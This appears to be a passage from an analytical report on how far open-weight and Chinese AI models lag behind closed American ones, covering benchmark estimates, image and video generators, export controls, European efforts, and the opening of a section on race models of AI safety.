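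Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks people focus too much on distillation and too little on training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, which the sellers later offer to followers at a steep discount. A follower can then catch up on the same tasks without copying the leader's model. Lambert gives no prices, so it is unclear how much of the followers' lag this explains.

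### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from three to ten months. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the ECI and, for hacking skills, on a similar cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Another analysis, from 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight wholly or partly private.

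| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (3.5 before rounding down) |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
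| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The rise from three months to four on the ECI may not mean that the lag grew. The earlier estimate has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently. In October 2025 it averaged only over levels of ability that open-weight models had already reached, which left out any level that only closed models had reached, however long ago. The daily average it used in May 2026 includes the time that open-weight models have gone without matching those levels.

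The gap between open-weight and closed models has also varied widely around these averages. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The most important difference is between public and private tests, because training for a benchmark is harder when the questions are secret. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do more of this training than makers of closed models, so its own figures may understate the lag. Results on *WeirdML*, a private test, support this idea. In mid-2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open-weight models had not matched o1's *WeirdML* results after 11 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 had matched o1 within about a month of o1's release.

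Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. All three benchmarks that the 17-benchmark analysis classed as reasoning tests were private, so open-weight models may be weaker at reasoning. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep the questions from the developers, and a faulty setup at the host can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have helped closed models. The true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than public tests suggest, but not necessarily twice as long.

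In cyber skills, the lag between open-weight and closed models can vary widely by task. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it matched only a closed model nearly seven months older. One such attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar lag of 5.7 months from a study with 291 tasks.

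Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind on its broader cyber index. A follower can therefore appear to have caught up on the basis of a single public benchmark when it has done so on only one kind of task.

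### Does the catch-up time keep halving?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have caught up twice as fast in each new period. For each of three periods, they measured how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed model on benchmarks from that time. Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo about 17 months after that model's launch in March 2023. A revised version of DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

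With only three intervals, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, since three different numbers in random order fall steadily one time in six. The exact halving also depends on which models Cloutier and colleagues picked. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the last interval is less than a third shorter than the one before it.

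The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On the ECI, the original DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Kimi K2.6, released 4.8 months after Opus 4.5, also scores higher than that model. By this measure, the catch-up time did not fall between the second and third periods. The evidence that it fell after the first period is stronger, since Epoch AI found that open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4.

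Cloutier and colleagues chose the periods and tests with hindsight, and they admit that developers can train for public benchmarks. Their measure also stops once an open-weight model matches the first leader of a period, though the frontier may be well ahead by then. If the catch-up time halved again, it would be about 2.4 months, less than the three months that Epoch AI allows for a training run, so followers would have to start training before they had seen the model they were trying to match.

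### Stable Diffusion and the tools built on it

Open weights mattered more to early image generators than to early text generators. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway. The model worked on compressed pictures, so it could run on a good home graphics card. DALL-E 2, by contrast, was available only through OpenAI's own service.

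Within months, people were changing Stable Diffusion in ways that its makers hadn't planned. With DreamBooth, a method from Google researchers, a user could teach the model a particular face or object from a few photographs. Others adapted LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers had invented for language models. LoRA leaves a layer's weights W fixed and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is a 1,000 × 8 table and A is an 8 × 1,000 table, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The correction fits in a small file that users can share, and thousands of them have shared theirs.

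ControlNet, from researchers at Stanford, lets users specify a pose or an outline for the image. It copies part of the generator, trains the copy to process the pose or outline, and feeds the copy's output into the original network. The connecting weights start at zero, so the copy doesn't affect the image until training changes them. ControlNet could not have been built on a service that returned only finished pictures, because it needs access to the generator's weights and internal layers.

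Developers have also used image models to make video generators. In 2023, Stability AI built Stable Video Diffusion by adding motion layers to one of its image models and training it on video clips. Because the image model's weights were open, outsiders could try the same approach without first training an image generator.

These tools made generators more useful but did not necessarily raise the frontier, because arena voters usually judge a model's ordinary output. But two of Stability AI's models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and then Stable Diffusion XL, had the highest ratings on Artificial Analysis's scale from December 2022 until DALL-E 3 arrived in September 2023, though the list omits the Midjourney versions of the time. Every later record on the list belongs to a closed model.

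### FLUX, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage and Wan

Several of Stable Diffusion's creators founded Black Forest Labs, which released FLUX.1 in August 2024. The company kept its best version, FLUX.1 [pro], closed. It distilled that model into FLUX.1 [dev], whose weights it published for non-commercial use. It also released a faster version, FLUX.1 [schnell], under a permissive licence. FLUX.1 interprets prompts using two older networks whose weights Google and OpenAI had published.

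Two large Chinese companies also released open-weight image models in the summer and autumn of 2025. Alibaba published Qwen-Image, which processes prompts with one of Alibaba's open-weight language models, and Tencent published HunyuanImage 3.0.

On 9 January 2026 the best open-weight image model on Arena had a rating of 1,150, against 1,243 for OpenAI's leading model. The 93-point gap means that voters chose the OpenAI model's picture about 63% of the time. The open-weight model was Tencent's, almost certainly HunyuanImage 3.0, and it was level, within the margins of error, with a Google model at 1,155. The Google model was probably the original Nano Banana, judging by its 704,639 votes, and that was released a month before HunyuanImage. Tencent had therefore been close behind the leaders in September, but Google and OpenAI had moved further ahead by January.

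Black Forest Labs' best open-weight model had 1,142 points and its best closed model had 1,167. Voters would prefer the closed model only 54% of the time, so a company can give away a model close to its best and still have a better one to sell. Alibaba's best open-weight model had 1,136 points. Stability AI's only entry had fallen 301 points behind the leader, which would win about 85% of comparisons against it.

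The current gap is harder to measure. In September 2026 the leading image model was 195 points above FLUX.2 [dev] on Artificial Analysis's scale, up from 105 points for the leader of December 2025. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore at most 195 points, and it is smaller if a newer open-weight model has passed FLUX.2 [dev]. Such a model would need a rating of about 1,102 for the gap to be as small as it was in January.

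Alibaba published the weights of its video model Wan 2.1 in February 2025. The model scored 6.5 percentage points below Google's Veo 3 on the VBench-2.0 benchmark. Alibaba also published the weights of Wan 2.2 in July, but in September it offered Wan 2.5 only through its own services.

MiniMax's H3 was still the best open-weight video model on 1 December 2026. It scored 85 points below the leader on Arena and about 24 below ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which Arena had already listed by 12 May. Open-weight video models were therefore at least 6.7 months behind closed ones then. The downloadable H3 may be weaker than its score suggests, because MiniMax withheld two of its modules and Arena may have tested the complete version.

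Images and video therefore have no single lag like the one for text. In the arenas, open-weight image models came very close to the leaders in 2025, but open-weight video models were well behind in late 2026. The arena results don't show whether distillation was the reason, and all the accusations described above concern language models.

### Do open weights push the leaders?

The argument that followers speed up leaders holds only if customers are willing to switch, and some are. Fireworks, a company that mainly runs open-weight models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown since.

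Lambert argues that competition from open-weight models forces leading developers to keep finding tasks at which their own models are clearly better. Many companies would gladly switch to a cheaper open-weight model if it did the same work. The leading developers are therefore spending heavily on code and computer use while they begin to train models for law, accounting and health care, where data is harder to get. Open weights may change what these developers work on, and benchmarks for older tasks would not measure some of the improvement.

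DeepSeek-R1 provides a rough test of whether open-weight releases speed up progress at the frontier. A week after its release in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But the frontier rose only 7.3 ECI points in the 233 days from o1 to GPT-5, or 11.5 points a year, below the average of 14 for reasoning models. R1 may have changed release dates without making research faster. One episode can't settle this, because the frontier might have risen even more slowly without R1, and new research takes time to reach a released model.

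### What a short lead is worth

Suppose being ahead earns a company an extra $500 million a month until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes 12 months, the lead is worth $6 billion, and a $3 billion research project that produces it makes a profit. If it takes four months, the lead is worth $2 billion and the same project loses money. A $1 billion project makes a profit in both cases, but in the second case the company needs a new one every four months to keep the extra income.

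Open-weight competition can speed up cheap improvements and discourage expensive ones. It also weakens Arrow's replacement effect, because a company has less reason to protect the profits of its old model if competition from a free model will soon erode them anyway. Progress at the frontier depends on how much the next advance costs compared with what a company can earn from it before others match it.

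Open-weight models offer similar ability for less money. AISI found that tasks which both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28 a task. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

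The fear that open-weight models would make leading unprofitable has not come true yet, and the leaders' income hasn't collapsed so far. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, while open-weight models were improving quickly. Staff at the researchers' own organisation still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the organisation's benchmarks. Reliable products and established customers can protect a company after it loses its benchmark lead. Still, Anthropic might have earned even more without open-weight rivals.

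Stability AI's history fits the pessimistic view better. The company gave away a leading image generator, struggled to earn enough to pay for its research, and lost many of the generator's developers. Its troubles also had other causes, but its former researchers learned from the experience and kept FLUX.1 [pro] closed.

### Why companies open and close their models

A company that is behind its competitors has little revenue to lose by publishing its weights, and it may gain users, reputation and improvements from outside developers. As it catches up, it has more revenue to lose and more reason to keep the weights private.

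Meta's choices follow this pattern only in part. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued for open release, citing privacy, safety through outside scrutiny and help from other developers. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a much stronger model than its predecessors, only through its own services, and it planned to offer open versions of the new generation "eventually", according to Epoch AI. Alibaba has also kept more of its best models closed. Baidu became more open and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success with R1 as a motive.

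Z.ai has switched between open and closed releases more than once. It published the weights of GLM-130B in 2022, launched GLM-4 in January 2024 and released an open-weight version with only 9 billion parameters that June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). It published the weights of its next major generation, GLM-5, in February 2026. In August, it initially limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners because of the model's hacking skills. Safety can therefore be a reason to close a model even for a company that has favoured open release.

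These decisions change the measured lag even if no model gets better or worse. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored 151.6. Closed models had passed Kimi's score by 18 November 2025, so the lag was at least five months when Kimi was released on 20 April 2026. Closed models did not pass Muse Spark's score until 5 February 2026. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag on 20 April would have been 2.4 months.

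Companies often have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold the weights of the models most likely to close the gap between open-weight and closed models. A persistent lag may therefore partly reflect what companies choose to release, as well as what the makers of open-weight models can build.

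## Competition between national blocs

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies and most of the leading closed ones from American companies, so the contest between open and closed models overlaps with a contest between countries. Governments can affect that contest in ways that companies can't, by paying for research, speeding up the construction of power plants, changing the law and stopping a rival from buying chips.

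### What the governments want

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. It recommends faster environmental permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, more electricity, lighter regulation and stricter enforcement of export controls. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, says the plan also directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition.

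In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council set goals for the country to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020 and to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A second programme, AI Plus, dates from August 2025 and puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy, with a target of more than 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. China could meet that target with models well behind the frontier, so not all of its government's AI goals require faster progress in the most advanced models.

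National rivalry can speed up improvement if a government that fears its rival provides money, energy, permits or protection from regulation. But the help has to lead companies to do something they would not have done anyway, and it has to reach the developers of the most advanced generators. Otherwise it only changes who pays for the work, or helps a lagging developer catch up.

### Did governments cause the spending?

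In the United States, companies pay for nearly all AI development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. Federal funding is much smaller. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which Congress passed largely out of concern about China, provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories over several years. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together equal at most about 0.1% of that $670 billion.

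The companies also announced these investments six months before the Action Plan. In January 2025, before Donald Trump returned to office, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. At the White House on 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, mostly with private money. DeepSeek had released R1 only the day before, so OpenAI and its partners must have planned the project before they could see how good R1 was.

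Investors may have been more willing to fund such projects because they expected the government to support an industry it considers vital. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to separate from investors' ordinary hope of profit.

The case for government influence is stronger for electricity and permits, because a company can't simply buy its way around a full power grid or a planning law. Carnegie sees grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening limits on American construction. CNAS (2025), another think tank, gave a similar warning. In the earlier hypothetical, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If quicker permits brought a tenth more compute into use, American developers would reach each new level about 14 days sooner (ln 1.1 / ln 12, or 3.8% of a year). The benefit would grow only if the reforms also let companies add compute faster every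 year.

Protecting developers from regulation speeds up improvement only where rules were holding them back. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers to report their largest training runs but had not limited the size of those runs, so revoking it reduced paperwork without giving developers more compute.

State support is easier to find in China. DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece, mentions incentives for model developers, energy subsidies for data centres and a planned $37 billion "data island" in Wuhu. It also links China's latest five-year plan to a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would increase capital spending by 65% in 2025. But that plan covers 2026 to 2030, and the Communist Party published its proposals for it only in October 2025, so the plan can't explain most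 of the increase.

Chinese companies seem to have responded to other companies at least as much as to the state. The state set its AI goals in 2017, but Baidu didn't launch its first rival to ChatGPT until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its research. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025.

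### How far behind are Chinese language models?

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

RAND's May 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in compute. Chinese models did not catch up on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's December data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest Chinese score, 145.3, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0. OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's score in April, so Chinese models ended the year more than eight months behind.

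Four months later, news reports on Stanford's AI Index gave the opposite impression. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it had collapsed to 2.7%. That figure is the 39-point Arena gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. With a gap of that size, voters would choose the American model only about 56% of the time.

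A gap in Arena scores that voters barely notice can still represent many months of progress. Arena's top text score rose by only 24 points between March and late November 2026. At that rate, the top score would take more than a year to rise by 39 points. Chinese models may therefore be nearly as pleasant to chat with as American ones but well behind them on harder work.

### The American government's estimate

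The widely reported figure of eight months comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects and used a simple version of the item-response formula that gives every task the same slope. It scaled the scores so that each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would complete half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

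DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of only two months, since its model did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Six of CAISI's nine tests show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
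| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model kept up on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the last three tests. DeepSeek may have trained it more for the public tests, as Epoch AI suspects of open-weight models in general. The public mathematics tests are also nearly saturated, so they can't show a large difference even if one exists.

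The result also depends on how CAISI weighted the subjects. Each subject counts for a fifth of the total, so the single test in hacking or in abstract puzzles counts as much as the three mathematics tests combined. About half of the total weight falls on the three tests, out of nine, where DeepSeek did worst. CAISI committed to the list of tests before seeing the scores, but it could still have favoured subjects in which it expected American models to be strong.

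CAISI has a stake in the answer because part of its job is to secure American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the gap widens, with independent measurements in which it stays about the same. But CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's average of seven, and in June CAISI put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, only six months behind.

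### Estimates since Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstated the result, because Kimi K3 was still 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, depending on how the lag is measured.

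scaling01 made the same calculation with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and got only 1.2 to 1.6 months. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of that index. Developers can practise such tasks extensively with reinforcement learning, and scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

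Kimi K3 was also well behind the best American models in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached an average of step 17 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what the public could do with them. Kimi K3's hosting setup also limited the testers to a small selection of tests.

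Newspapers often report the US-China gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% in May and 6% in June, after a year in which the gap averaged 10% to 15%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, "the lowest on record". Benchmark percentages have a real zero, unlike arena ratings, but the gap on a test shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach full marks.

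*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that by 8 December no Chinese model was left in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. In January the gap had been only 4 points.

Much of that change could come from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in the meantime, giving 60% of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55% to complicated agent tasks. On the revised index, the gap was already 12 points before it grew to 18. Those last six points are a real change, measured on one scale. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The other eight points mix real change with the effect of harder and less public questions. scaling01's July trend lines, which showed Chinese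 models overtaking American ones on this index in late 2027, already look doubtful.

### Limiting China's chips

Export controls are the clearest test of what governments can do, because they directly limit access to compute. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions that complied with the rule, and a year later the government banned those too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, one of the weaker versions.

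The difference in compute between American and Chinese developers is large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about 11 months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to a shortage of about 4.3-fold (12 to the power 7/12), so Chinese developers facing a tenfold shortage would have made up a factor of about 2.3 by other means, such as better algorithms, copied methods and distillation. This fits Epoch AI's view that such means help a good deal but probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. The calculation is only a rough check because the growth rate is invented.

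If Chinese developers always had a tenth of the leaders' compute, they would improve at the same speed as the leaders, but some months behind. Export controls would slow their improvement only by shrinking that fraction every year. For example, if American compute grew fourfold a year and Chinese compute threefold, the lag would lengthen by about 1.4 months each year.

Epoch AI guesses that the overall ratio has not changed much so far, which would explain why the lag hasn't changed much either. It doubts that the gap will narrow in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while China struggles to make enough advanced chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap may actually be widening.

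None of this shows how far behind China would be without controls. The ECI data on China's lag start in 2023, after the first rule, so they can't be compared with an earlier period. The controls also haven't been tight, since smugglers brought banned chips into China and Chinese companies legally rented others in data centres abroad. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in the technology publication The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chip access this way, and that these chips were vital for training Kimi K3.

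### The rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department moved to close this route in November 2026 with a rule that took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, says the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. They also need one for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

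The rule should hurt developers that rented most of their chips abroad more than those that used chips inside China, so it offers a better test than the leaky controls before it. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. But existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, and models already in training may not need the lost chips. Huxiu reported a wider gap on 8 December, 19 days after the rule took effect, which is therefore not evidence that the rule works.

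Several other changes will make later evidence hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more strictly in September. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was stopping all sales to China, where the government had been blocking imports of its chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones. Parekh also reports that researchers at DeepSeek expected the gap to grow from between three and six months to about nine. Their estimate, made in October before the chip rule, assumed a complete end to distillation, so it isn't a forecast of the rule's effects.

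### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some observers think the controls have partly backfired. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, argues in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that they forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". A company with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that use less compute. If its training runs are small, it also loses less money when a risky method fails.

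The Chinese lab DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs by storing a compressed record of the text it has already processed. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) treats efficiency as part of the explanation for China's progress, alongside American accusations of distillation.

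An efficient laboratory would still do better with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Finding efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works in larger models. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

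Kimi K3 is weak evidence for the scarcity argument. DW reports that it matched Claude in some tests with far less computing power. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and scaling01 finds that it reasons less efficiently than American models. Its developer, Moonshot, seems to have caught up partly by building a larger model on rented American chips.

Scarcity may have led some Chinese developers to good ideas, but it hasn't given them a lasting advantage in efficiency. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. But by December, according to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's index and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

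### The gap and the world frontier

A policy can widen the gap between two countries without making the best models improve any faster. For example, the American lead over China would grow from seven months to twelve if Chinese developers improved their models more slowly while American developers kept improving theirs at the same rate.

Export controls could speed up the American frontier a little by leaving more chips for American companies. A tenth more compute would again be worth about two weeks of progress. But controls could also slow the frontier, because American developers can use methods that Chinese laboratories publish, such as MLA and GRPO, and a laboratory with fewer chips will probably discover fewer of them. If scarcity instead leads to better algorithms, publishing them would help the leaders too, so the frontier might advance faster while the gap stays the same.

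Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which could eventually increase the world's supply. That effect is small for now. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI compute in 2026 as those of Huawei, China's leading supplier. Electricity is less of an obstacle for China. According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), China will have more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026 and the United States 56. The United States will therefore have about 2.3 times as much capacity, a far smaller gap than the one in compute between the leading companies, though these figures include data centres that do other work.

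Washington's response to Kimi K3 was mostly aimed at China. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and his treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. The November rule followed. None of these measures gives American developers new chips, power stations or research grants. If national rivalry mainly leads each government to obstruct the other's companies, it could slow the followers without advancing the frontier.

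Companies also have reasons to encourage such measures. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic may well believe this, but tighter controls would also weaken some of its cheapest competitors. When a government and a company both call for winning the race, it is hard to tell which is influencing the other.

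### Chinese companies at the frontier of video

In video, by contrast, Chinese companies have built leading models themselves. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 took first place on Arena from Google in the spring of 2026, and in September Everlyn and colleagues still described Seedance as the state of the art.

By 1 December, Google had retaken the lead on Arena with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which had overtaken Veo, its older family of video models, as its best. Several Chinese companies were close behind. Voters would choose Google's video over one from Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 about 55% of the time, and over one from ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 about 58% of the time. On Artificial Analysis's ranking of video with sound, two Chinese models shared first place. OpenAI no longer competed in video generation.

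The export controls also applied to these companies but didn't keep them from the top. One possible reason is that ByteDance and Kuaishou run some of the world's largest short-video services, which give them experience with video, many potential customers and perhaps better training data. ByteDance is also far richer than a start-up such as Moonshot and can afford more compute. Nobody has published a comparison of training compute for the leading video generators, so it is unclear how much the chip shortage affects them.

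If tighter controls slow Chinese video developers, they could also slow the world frontier. Without Seedance 2.0, the top video score on Arena would have risen later in 2026. In text, removing every Chinese model would not change any record on the ECI, although American developers might have felt less pressure without those models.

Rivalry between states is also a weak explanation for the progress in video. Governments value AI mainly for its military and economic uses, and a model that generates short clips is less obviously useful for either than one that writes code or finds security flaws. A simpler explanation is that ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and MiniMax are competing for the same customers.

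In this competition, image generators fall between text and video generators. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 had the highest Artificial Analysis rating of any image model released up to September 2025. Google passed it two months later, and Google and OpenAI have set every record since.

### Europe

Europe shows that access to chips is not enough. France's Mistral can buy the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can't. Yet Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, had an ECI score that the frontier had reached about 16 months earlier, around the release of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024. That lag is more than twice the average for Chinese models.

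Money probably accounts for much of the difference, since access to chips is of little use to a company that can't afford enough of them. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. These take years to build, so Mistral's position in April 2026 is weak evidence of whether public money can work. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

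Europe has done much better in images. On 9 January 2026, the best model from Germany's Black Forest Labs ranked fourth on Arena's text-to-image list, behind one OpenAI model and two from Google and ahead of every Chinese model. It trailed OpenAI's leading model by 76 points, which means voters would choose OpenAI's picture about 61% of the time. In April, GPT Image 2 put OpenAI much further ahead. The founders' experience with Stable Diffusion may have helped Black Forest Labs more than any government's support.

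## Delays and withheld models

If rivalry between companies drives the pace of improvement, a company that holds back a model should fall behind its rivals, while the frontier keeps advancing at almost the same speed. Developers have held back several well-known models since 2022, which allows a rough test.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).

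The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others, so a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

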